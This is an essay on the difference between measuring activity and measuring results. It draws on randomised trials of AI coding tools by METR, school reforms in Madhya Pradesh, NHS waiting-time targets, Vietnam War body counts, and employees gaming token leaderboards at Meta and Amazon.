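Weisburd and colleagues estimate that patrol spread over a large area has about half the effect of patrol at hot spots, so in Grove's terms it has less leverage. But a department that measures patrol by hours counts an hour on a quiet street the same as an hour at a hot spot.

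### School improvement plans in Madhya Pradesh

Well-managed schools tend to have better test scores, so the government of Madhya Pradesh, a large state in central India, had good reason to try to improve school management. In 2014 it launched Shaala Gunvatta (school quality assurance), according to IDR's *Why an ineffective school improvement programme was scaled up*. Schools were to receive a detailed assessment, a rating, and an improvement plan based on the findings.

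The economists Karthik Muralidharan and Abhijeet Singh evaluated the programme by comparing schools randomly chosen for it with others that carried on as before. The sample included more than 5,000 government schools, according to *The Impact of a Public Sector Management Program on Student Learning Outcomes*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The trial took place in 2015 and 2016.

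Nearly all the schools in the programme completed their assessments, and the ratings were informative. But the schools didn't function any better than the comparison schools, and their pupils didn't learn any more. The government still regarded the programme as a success, and it became the model for a national one. Muralidharan and Singh later examined the expanded version in Madhya Pradesh and found that it hadn't improved learning either.

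For an improvement plan to help a child, the head teacher has to act on it, teachers have to change what they do in class, and the child has to learn more as a result. The programme recorded the plan but none of these later steps. An official in the state capital could see that nearly all schools had completed an assessment. This was a real administrative achievement in a school system of that size, and it showed that the programme had been carried out, but it was a mistake to conclude that the programme had worked.

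The programme also gave schools little reason to do more than the paperwork, because it didn't change anyone's pay, promotion prospects or accountability. Muralidharan and Singh interviewed officials who worked with the schools and found that its main effect in practice was more reporting and forms.

Test scores alone might not have corrected the mistake. If scores had risen equally in schools with and without plans, an official who looked only at schools with plans would probably have credited the plans.

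Completed plans were also a weaker measure than the proven heart-attack treatments in Mant and Hicks, because nobody had shown that schools with improvement plans teach better than schools without them.

A better-run school may take longer than two years to produce better-educated children, an example of Grove's time offset, so test scores alone would be weak evidence that the programme had failed. But the researchers also looked at how the schools functioned, which should have changed first, and found no improvement. A more serious limit is that they tested only one version of the programme. The same plans might have helped if somebody had checked whether schools carried them out, or if head teachers had gained something by doing so.

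### Experienced programmers with early-2025 AI

In Madhya Pradesh, the people who thought the activity had worked were mostly observing it from a distance. In a trial by METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, the people doing the work misjudged it themselves. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

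Each developer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers tossed a simulated coin for each job to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each, and reported how long they worked, including time spent on any changes reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour whether or not they could use AI. When they could, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

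METR's trial held the output fixed and measured the developers' time. The developers listed the jobs before the coin toss, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into three. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, which AI can increase without getting any more work done.

The result was the percentage change in that time:

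change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The jobs took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, while economists had predicted a reduction of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The simple averages gave a slowdown of 34%, but the jobs assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. The researchers used the developers' own forecasts to adjust for this.

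After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. If a job would take 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 with AI. A developer who thought this was a 20% saving must have believed the job would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes, which overestimates the time needed without AI by nearly half. The developers' forecasts were a reasonable guide to which jobs would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

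The researchers recorded the developers' screens and labelled what they were doing about every ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its work and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might help explain why they thought it was quicker. The researchers found no clear evidence on whether the reduced effort contributed to the slowdown.

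With AI, the developers also produced 47% more lines of code per hour they had expected a job to take. A company that measured its programmers by lines of code would have seen a large improvement in work that METR found to be slower. Some of the extra code may have been useful, for example if it added features or tests that developers would otherwise have left out, and the 19% slowdown would then overstate the loss. But the researchers judged the quality of the finished work to be similar with and without AI.

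The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% slower to 39% slower, so the true slowdown could have been trivial. The developers also knew their code unusually well. They slowed down more on the jobs they were most familiar with, and often said that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up people working on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also expected better AI systems to speed up developers like these.

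### METR's second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers were using AI agents. It recruited 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (early 2025) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
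| Second trial: returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial: new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The slowdown had apparently gone, although both newer estimates are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger than these figures suggest, because the trial had started to leave out the people and tasks that AI helped most.

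Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

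Leaving jobs out of a trial can greatly change the saving it measures. In an invented example, a developer has ten jobs. Eight take two hours each without AI, and AI cuts that time by 5%. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a saving of 66%. If she keeps the two long jobs out of the trial, METR will record a saving of 5%.

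But 66% may also be too high. Without AI, she might never have spent 40 hours on those two jobs, in which case AI didn't save her that time. It let her do something extra, which is worth having but may not be worth 40 hours of her work.

METR's later research runs into the same difficulty. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of METR's technical staff finished the tasks they gave to an AI agent between 1.5 and 13 times faster. METR treated this as a loose upper limit on their productivity gain, since people choose which tasks to give to an agent. *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) describes a survey that asked 349 technical workers both how much faster they were with AI and how much more value they created. The two can differ, for example when a researcher uses AI to build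 an interactive display of some data that would have taken too long to be worth building by hand. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast but creating at most about twice as much value. These are people's own estimates, and the first trial is a good reason to be careful with them.

Others have tried to correct the second trial for the missing jobs and developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI. The analyst did this to see how much the selection might matter and didn't offer the figure as a best guess.

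The second trial has wide intervals and serious selection problems, so it is much better evidence that the 19% slowdown is out of date than of how large the speedup has become. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which each developer either uses AI for everything or doesn't use it at all. Assigning developers this way would stop them from choosing which jobs to submit, but finding developers willing to give up AI completely would be even harder. Companies' own records cover far more people and don't depend on volunteers, but they usually lack random assignment.

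### What random assignment can settle

Random assignment is the best available way to find out whether an activity caused a result in a particular place. Without it, the Minneapolis police couldn't easily have distinguished the effect of their patrols from a fall in crime that would have happened anyway, and METR would have had to rely on developers' belief that they had saved time.

The result of a field experiment may not hold elsewhere. Patrol had a clearer effect at 55 street corners than across whole beats, and AI may have a different effect on a new program than on one with a million lines of code. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suggest that the difference between programs explains much of the disagreement between METR's first trial and a set of field experiments in which developers with AI completed 26% more tasks a week. This is plausible, but they found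 no study designed to test it.

A field experiment doesn't explain why an activity failed. METR's researchers considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, found evidence for five, and warned against relying heavily on any one. The trial in Madhya Pradesh tested assessments, ratings and plans together, so it can't show which one failed, or whether all three needed incentives to work.

A field experiment doesn't help if the researchers measure activity instead of results. If Muralidharan and Singh had counted completed improvement plans, they would have found a very large effect, because the comparison schools had no plans to complete. METR would have reported that AI made experienced developers far more productive if it had counted lines of code.

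## What organisations' own records show

The hard part of using an organisation's own records is working out what the figures would have been if nothing had changed.

In *Parkinson's Law*, Parkinson (1955) used staffing records to argue that the number of officials grows whether or not there is any work for them. The essay is largely satire, but it includes figures from the British Admiralty, which ran the navy.

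| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (the largest warships) in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

Parkinson's explanation is that an overworked official would rather have two subordinates than share the job with a rival, and that the new officials then make work for each other. In his example, seven people end up doing what one did before. They spend all day drafting, amending and passing round one reply, and late in the evening the senior official produces the same letter he would have written alone.

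The Admiralty figures don't show this, because they count officials and ships but not letters. The number of ships is also a poor measure of how much work the officials had. Parkinson mentions that naval technology was changing fast, and that a treaty limited the number of ships from 1922. He argues that new technology should mainly have added staff in the dockyards, where the number of officials rose by only 40%. But staff in London also had to order the new submarines and plan how to use them.

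A bigger problem is that Parkinson gives Admiralty figures for only two dates, 1914 and 1928, with a world war between them. If the Admiralty hired thousands of officials during the war and then spent ten years slowly getting rid of them, it could still have had more in 1928 than in 1914. Parkinson says the growth was uneven but gives no figures for the years between. His figures for the Colonial Office are better, because they cover five dates and rise each time, from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954. But some of those extra officials may have been needed to prepare colonies for independence.

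People can choose start and end dates that make a staffing trend support their case. When an MP asked about Parkinson's law in December 1955, the chancellor, R. A. Butler, replied that the non-industrial civil service had shrunk by about 50,000 since October 1951, according to Hansard (1955), the record of Parliament.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

Hospital waiting times make a better test, because England set strict targets for them and Scotland, which had the same kind of health service, didn't. They also help show whether organisations can avoid the problems of activity measures by setting targets for output. The "efficiency index" that Mant and Hicks criticised had encouraged hospitals to do more per pound, but from 2000 the government concentrated on how long patients waited for planned treatment. By the auditors' definitions, treatment within six months is an output, because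 the patient receives it.

The limit on waits fell from 18 months in 2000 to 12 months in 2003, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE, a health economics research organisation. From 2001 the government also published a star rating for each health service organisation, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, called this system "targets and terror" because managers with poor results risked being publicly shamed and sacked.

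Bevan and Hood compared the system with Soviet economic planning, where managers had gamed their targets in three main ways. Some held back, because a very good year would bring a harder target the next year. Some who were already beating the target let their performance slip towards it. Under a six-month limit, for instance, a hospital that treats everyone within four months gains nothing by staying that fast. Others neglected whatever the target left out, such as quality. Giving all managers the same fixed target stops them holding back, but gives the best ones more reason to let their performance slip.

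England had a similar problem with a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. In many places, patients couldn't book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead, which helped meet the target but didn't help anyone who wanted an appointment the following week. A voter raised this with Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign, and he apparently had no answer.

So a hospital that reports meeting its target may have improved, or it may have neglected other patients, found a loophole or altered its figures. Bevan and Hood point out that the government can't tell which from the reported figures alone. Their article for doctors, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), found improvement on the key targets but suggested that some of it came from manipulated data. Hood's *Gaming in targetworld* (2006), which drew on documents and interviews with senior officials,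 suggested that all three Soviet kinds of gaming had appeared in British public services.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, tested whether waits really fell by comparing how the share of people waiting more than 6, 9 and 12 months changed in England and in Scotland. They found that the targets reduced long waits in England using both published and unpublished data, though the size of the difference between the two countries depended on which data they used.

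*Do Waiting time targets work?*, the University of Bristol's summary of the project, reports that shorter waits that weren't the focus of the policy also fell. This matters because a hospital can get rid of its longest waits just by reordering the queue. Suppose one patient has waited 11 months with a minor problem and another has waited two months with a serious one. Under a 12-month limit, a manager has good reason to treat the first patient first, even if a doctor would choose the second. But if hospitals had only reordered their queues, other people's waits should have become longer.

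Some hospitals probably met their targets by treating the longest waiters ahead of more urgent cases. *Space, place and (waiting) time* cites research which found that hospitals did this, and that they did little extra work overall. These findings are hard to reconcile with the fall in shorter waits, unless fewer people were joining the queue.

The supply of care also increased in the 2000s, and the King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* found that this was associated with shorter waits. The comparison with Scotland allows for anything that changed equally in both countries, but if England added more capacity than Scotland, some of the improvement attributed to the targets may have come from that.

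Gaming may also increase with time. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* found that New Zealand hospitals became better at gaming a limit on the length of emergency department stays the longer the limit was in place. Setting a target also doesn't provide the doctors needed to meet it. By 2024 the English health service was missing nine of its eleven main waiting-time targets, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024).

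The English targets probably reduced waits, though some managers cheated. Targeting output instead of activity was more worthwhile, because a patient treated sooner benefits even if the hospital was only trying to protect its star rating. But it didn't stop people from gaming the target or show the government how much of the improvement was real.

### Comparing programmers with those of a year earlier

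AI coding tools spread so quickly that researchers had no reliable comparison group of non-users. By 2025, a developer who showed no sign of using AI might still have been using it privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared people who took up an AI tool with similar people from a year earlier.

They identified the adopters from Microsoft's records of its coding tools and from traces that AI tools leave in public code. They matched each adopter with a developer who had never visibly adopted any of the tools. For most tools, the match had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had made a similar number of commits in the previous 11 weeks. The date matters because people often take up a new tool at the start of a busy period. If the match wasn't busy too, the tool would get credit for work the adopter would have done anyway.

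They then measured each person against their own past:

effect = (adopter's weekly count ÷ adopter's earlier average) − (match's weekly count ÷ match's earlier average)

For example, if an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10, her output is 2.5 times its earlier level. If her match goes from 4 to 5, or 1.25 times, the estimated effect is the difference between the two ratios, 1.25, which is reported as an increase of 125%.

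The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types.

| | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer | Agents working alone | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
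| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

The last column needs careful reading because it adds up three separate estimates. The autocomplete figures come from people who took it up in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. Nobody measured one group before and after it adopted all three. The combined figure for releases also includes no separate estimate for agents working alone, because the researchers couldn't divide a project's releases between the agent and the developer. The figures for a single kind of tool are safer to use. With agents that work alongside the developer, code rose to 8.4 times its earlier level and releases to 1.2 times, which is still a large gap.

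### How far to trust the figures

The estimates are averages of each person's percentage change, so someone who rarely wrote code counts as much as someone who wrote it all day. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although together they make only 11% more commits.

The change in lines of code with agents that work alongside developers varied greatly depending on how much code the developers had written before. Lines of code rose by more than 13,000% among the tenth who had written the least and by 220% among the fifth tenth, just below the middle, but fell by 3% among the tenth who had written the most. Releases rose by 35% among the fifth tenth of developers ranked by their earlier releases. So code still increased much more than releases for people in the middle of the range, but the figure of 17.3 is a bad guide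 to what will happen if you give these tools to a full-time programmer.

To check the matching, Demirer and colleagues also looked at people who adopted two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). If the method were picking up busy spells, these people would also seem to have become more productive.

| | GitHub Pro | Docker | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer |
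|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +179% | +183% | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +14% | +23% | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | −23% | +22% | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +8% | +12% | +10% | +20% |

The agents pass this test for code and commits. Even if busy spells explain all of Docker's 23%, about 86 percentage points of the agents' 109% remain.

Autocomplete does much worse. Its users had smaller increases in both pull requests and releases than Docker users did. For agents, subtracting Docker's 12% from the release figure leaves only about 8%. Subtracting all of it probably understates the agents' effect, because Docker may itself help people release software, but the true effect on releases could easily be half the headline figure.

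Other checks are more reassuring. Adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption, and the 36% increase in commits from autocomplete isn't far from the 26% increase in tasks that earlier field experiments found.

The data cover only public projects, so software that companies write for their own use is mostly missing. Using Microsoft's internal records, Demirer and colleagues estimated that they had identified about 24% of the people using agents that work alone, though they could see about 73% of what those people did with the agents.

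The number of releases may also understate the benefit. A release counts as one whether it contains one small fix or fifty new features. Releases also come some time after the code is written, which is an example of Grove's time offset, and the effect on releases built up gradually. The researchers had no direct measure of quality, so they couldn't tell whether the new releases were better than the old ones.

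### More apps, but no more use of them

A release still doesn't show whether anyone wants the software, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Apple's store gained about 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new apps on Google's store had been falling for years, but it recovered from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser also increased, but additions to SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, didn't accelerate.

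The researchers then added up the use each month's new apps got in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the others. Total use didn't rise on any store. On Apple's, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The app store data has no comparison group, so this evidence is weaker than the matched estimates. Still, it suggests that people aren't using much of the extra software. The software may be bad, or people may have no time for more apps. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

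They go further and argue that the new apps can't have helped people much by meeting their needs better, because such apps would have attracted at least a modest audience. That seems too strong. If the share of new apps reaching 10 ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number reaching it still rises as long as the number of new apps grows by more than half. An app written for a local running club may also be very useful to its eight users.

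### Why more code may not mean much more software

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to a bottleneck. AI can write code quickly, but a person still has to review it, combine it with other people's work and decide when to release it. If these stages don't speed up, code piles up waiting for them.

Demirer and colleagues model each stage as combining the work that arrives from the previous stage with new effort. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one ingredient can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, code and review are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without extra review. At higher values, a team with plenty of code can manage with less review. They estimated the elasticity at about 0.25, which is low enough that extra code adds little without extra review.

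To see what this implies, take a single stage where code and human review have equal weight, and measure each as a multiple of its starting level. With an elasticity of 0.25, the model becomes:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If code and review both stay at 1, output is 1. If AI multiplies code by 17.3 and review stays the same, 17.3⁻³ is about 0.0002, so the code term almost disappears:

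output = (0.0001 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Output rises by only 26%. Most of that gain comes from the first doubling of code, which already raises output by 21%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if code doubles | Output if code rises 17.3 times | Output with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 4.16 | No limit |

Extra review adds much more to output when code is this plentiful. If the team with 17.3 times as much code also doubles its review, its output rises from 1.26 to 2.52. In an interview with Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer therefore recommends moving people to the later stages, such as merging and releasing.

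The 1.26 in this example is close to the observed 1.3 for releases only by coincidence. The researchers' version has five stages in a row and gives incoming work a weight of 0.75 at each. With those values, multiplying code by 17.3 would raise releases by only about 9%. The actual increase was larger, probably because agents also help with later stages, for example by opening pull requests.

The model is simplified because it keeps human effort at each stage fixed, whereas a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. The researchers also estimated the elasticity from the autocomplete figures, which barely differ from those for Docker. Docker's figures shrink in the same way, from 183% for lines of code to 12% for releases, although Docker doesn't write code. Part of the pattern may therefore have nothing to do with AI or review. Lines of code are easy to increase,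 since copying in one large file can add thousands.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of a bottleneck, from a mid-sized software company that it doesn't name. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on how much AI its developers could use.

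The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and his colleagues compared each developer's pull requests before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised pull requests to 46% above their earlier level by April 2026. Pull requests rose about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of the increase came as they used it more.

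The 1.46 figure is uncertain because the developers chose how much to use AI, and productive people may have used more of it. Other methods put the average effect of adoption between 14% and 42%, and the estimates from the two most cautious methods were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The gain was concentrated in newer code. In projects created before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits the slowdown that METR found among developers working on mature projects.

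Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt the increase in pull requests, because a developer can double their count by splitting each one in half. He and colleagues checked for this and found that pull requests had become larger. The median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with 10 lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The increase in the number of pull requests also followed each developer's own adoption of AI more than the date of the June announcement. Developers who were splitting their work to please managers could have started in June, without waiting until they adopted AI.

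The extra output went beyond routine maintenance. The researchers estimated that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, pull requests for new features had risen 2.1 times and those for bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, so there was no sign that the company was merging a lot of code and later removing it.

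This is good evidence against simple cheating, but it doesn't show that the extra work was valuable. AI often writes longer code than a person would, so a larger pull request may not achieve more. The researchers sorted pull requests mainly by their titles, which AI may word differently than people do. Reversals reflect only mistakes that somebody notices fairly soon, and a badly organised program can take years to cause problems.

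The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because it had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
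| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything, both before and after. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same author.

None of this affected the company's target, because a merged pull request counts the same whether a colleague spent an hour on it or nobody looked at it. The target didn't include the cost of AI either. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That works out at about $19 per pull request, up from less than $2, though it is still cheap compared with an engineer's time.

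### Whether a merged pull request is an output

The two studies measured different stages of software development, so their findings are compatible. Demirer and colleagues found little extra software, although pull requests rose to 2.5 times the earlier level with all tools combined. The study by He and colleagues found that a company had doubled its engineers' productivity by the company's own measure. That study did not include records of releases or of what customers used, so the company's customers could have received twice as many improvements or hardly any more.

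The company's way of coping also fits the bottleneck model. It automated some of the review and did the rest less thoroughly, which let more code through. Under that model, merged pull requests would have risen much less if people had still done all the review as thoroughly as before.

He and colleagues treat the number of pull requests as a measure of activity. That is right for the company as a whole, but it sells online software, and many such businesses release merged changes to customers within hours. If this one does, its merged pull requests are closer to outputs than those of a project that publishes a new version twice a year.

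A merged pull request was less clearly an output by the end of the ten months, because colleagues were checking a smaller share of the work. The average developer's merged pull requests doubled. By the shares in the table, the number reviewed by a person rose from about 19 to 30 a month, but the number that a colleague had examined closely enough to leave a written comment rose only from about 8 to 9.

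Some of the others may have been fine, since a good reviewer can approve a simple change without comment, and an AI reviewer may catch mistakes that a tired person would miss. But the company was using the same measure for work that had gone through a different process. Grove's paired indicators would have helped. If the company had tracked the share of pull requests with a written human comment alongside the number merged, its managers would have seen that share fall as merges rose, and could have decided whether that was acceptable.

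## Two cases of managing by activity: the Vietnam War and AI token rankings

The company that He and colleagues studied at least counted work that a person or an AI reviewer had accepted. American commanders in Vietnam, and managers at several technology companies in 2026, often tracked figures that could double without any change in the results they cared about. The evidence for both cases comes from records and interviews, without a comparison group.

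### What the army counted in Vietnam

In the Second World War, American commanders could follow their progress on a map. In June 1944 they took the beaches of Normandy, and three weeks later the port of Cherbourg. When US ground troops arrived in South Vietnam in 1965, to defend its government against communist insurgents (the Vietcong) and the North Vietnamese army, they found no front line to push forward. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) describes how they looked for something else to measure.

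One of his examples is Operation Attleboro, a hunt for a Vietcong division near the Cambodian border in the autumn of 1966. The operation produced many statistics.

| Operation Attleboro | Amount | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies flown in | Nearly 8,900 tons | Input |
| Flights by US aircraft (sorties) | More than 1,600 | Activity |
| Bombs and other ordnance dropped | 12,000 tons | Activity |
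| Artillery rounds fired on 8 November | More than 14,000 | Activity |
| Enemy casualties reported | 1,016 | Output |

The numbers of sorties, bombs and shells measure the American effort, as would a count of the days a unit spent in the field. A sortie counts the same whether its bombs hit a bunker or an empty patch of jungle. HistoryNet's *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam*, a review of the book Daddis based on his research, also lists operations conducted and ambushes set among the things the army counted.

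Enemy casualties, by contrast, are an output because they record an effect on people outside the army. But they were a poor measure too. Soldiers in dense jungle had to estimate them, and sometimes exaggerated or counted the same body twice. Even going by the reported total, US aircraft dropped about 12 tons of ordnance for each casualty.

At a conference in February 1966, the US commander, General William Westmoreland, was told to wear down enemy forces as fast as they could put new men into the field. Even an accurate body count couldn't have shown whether he was succeeding, because he also needed to know how many recruits were replacing the dead.

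The enemy also had a lot of control over the number. After the first week of November, the Vietcong division refused to fight and withdrew towards Cambodia, then returned after the Americans left. Its political organisation in the villages had survived. General William DePuy, who had taken charge of the fighting, was very satisfied with the results.

The same conference had asked Westmoreland to increase the share of the population living in secure areas. None of the figures in the table measures that share, and a unit could have raised all of them without making any village safer.

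### What the commanders knew

In the book version, *No Sure Victory*, Daddis (2011) rejects the common claim that the army judged the war by body counts alone. The US command's monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports covered air sorties, weapons losses, the security of roads, hamlet defences, and control of population and territory. The command tried to measure what mattered, but it had no reliable way to tell whether an area was "secure" or "pacified". A fall in attacks, for example, could mean that the insurgents had lost a district, or that they controlled it so completely that they had nobody left to fight.

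In *Embracing the Fog of War*, a RAND study of Vietnam and Afghanistan, Connable (2012) blames this kind of failure on centralised assessment that depends too much on numbers. Adding up figures from hundreds of districts makes the problem worse, because the total doesn't distinguish quiet districts that the government holds from quiet districts that it has lost. Connable recommends "contextual assessment", which keeps the figures together with an explanation of local conditions.

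Many officers knew that the figures were weak. The command had realised even before Westmoreland took over that counting the dead wasn't enough. In a 1974 survey of army generals who had served in Vietnam, 55% called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress. American troops had left by then, so the answers may partly reflect hindsight. But General Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland, thought during the war that the right measure was the security of the population, though he never revised the command's measures. General Julian Ewell, by contrast, defended body counts.

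Ewell and Abrams disagreed about how to win the war as well as how to measure it. Daddis argues that the army never settled whether its main job was to destroy North Vietnamese units or to free villages from insurgent influence. Staff officers therefore had no basis for choosing among their measures, so they collected almost everything and, in Daddis's words, "in a real sense, measured nothing". A body count made some sense for a battle against regular troops in the Central Highlands, but very little for a village in the Mekong Delta.

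This suggests that the problem lay more in strategy than in metrics, which seems mostly right. Even with a perfect survey of villagers' loyalties, Westmoreland would still have had to decide whether to put villages or enemy divisions first. But the survey might have shown DePuy that Attleboro had left the Vietcong's hold on the villages intact, which few American commanders realised at the time. Daddis also holds that the lack of useful measures significantly damaged the American war effort. That is harder to establish, because nobody can say how the same army would have fought with better measures.

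### Meta's token ranking

In early April 2026, the news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by how many tokens they used. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), the leaderboard was called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". People call this kind of competitive use "tokenmaxxing".

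In 30 days, Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million each. The top user's total was 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At the list price of $5 per million tokens, that user's tokens would have cost Meta $1.4 million and all employees' tokens about $300 million, though a customer of that size probably pays less.

A token is about three-quarters of a word, so 281 billion tokens in 30 days is roughly 80,000 words a second. Nobody can have read more than a tiny fraction of that. The figure mostly reflects the work of AI agents, which often process the same files repeatedly. Munis reports that some employees kept agents running for hours to raise their numbers.

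The board came down two days after the news broke. The reason given in the closing notice was that people had shared its data outside the company, and there was no mention of waste. Meta told *Fortune* that the employee had chosen to take it down without being asked by the company. The closure didn't end Meta's token counting, because the company also has an official token dashboard for software engineers.

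Meta's staff had some reason to care about an unofficial board. Meta's head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January the company introduced bonuses of 200% or more for the highest performers. An employee unsure how a manager would judge impact might have thought that a high rank couldn't hurt, even though using AI isn't the same as having an impact with it.

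### Amazon's ranking, and two accounts of why it closed

Amazon's ranking, KiroRank, scored employees on their use of AI tools, including Kiro, the company's coding assistant. It closed in May 2026, and Amazon and its employees gave different accounts of why.

According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), Amazon announced internally that the project had achieved its goal of making people aware of what AI could do for software development. A spokesperson said that employees had created KiroRank as a test version and that it was never an approved tool. The spokesperson also said that Amazon doesn't require teams to use AI, doesn't treat AI use as a measure of performance, and monitors tokens to understand costs.

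Several employees told 404 Media, a technology news site, that they suspected Amazon had closed the ranking because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Some admitted cheating, including one who did so after managers said they weren't using AI enough. An employee quoted by Tech Newsday described how people could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs, and called working out how to do more of this "the most fun I've had at work".

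Statements by one of Amazon's own executives support the employees' account of why the ranking was closed. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" and acknowledged that the ranking had created extra costs despite its good intentions. The two explanations are compatible, because a ranking can first get people to try a tool and later lead them to waste money.

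The accounts of performance reviews may both be accurate too. A company can have no policy of judging people by their AI use while an individual manager brings it up in a review. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that employees had been assured token counts wouldn't affect reviews, but worried that managers were watching anyway. Amazon also had a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Ridgway would have expected people to adjust their work to meet the measures, whatever the company told them.

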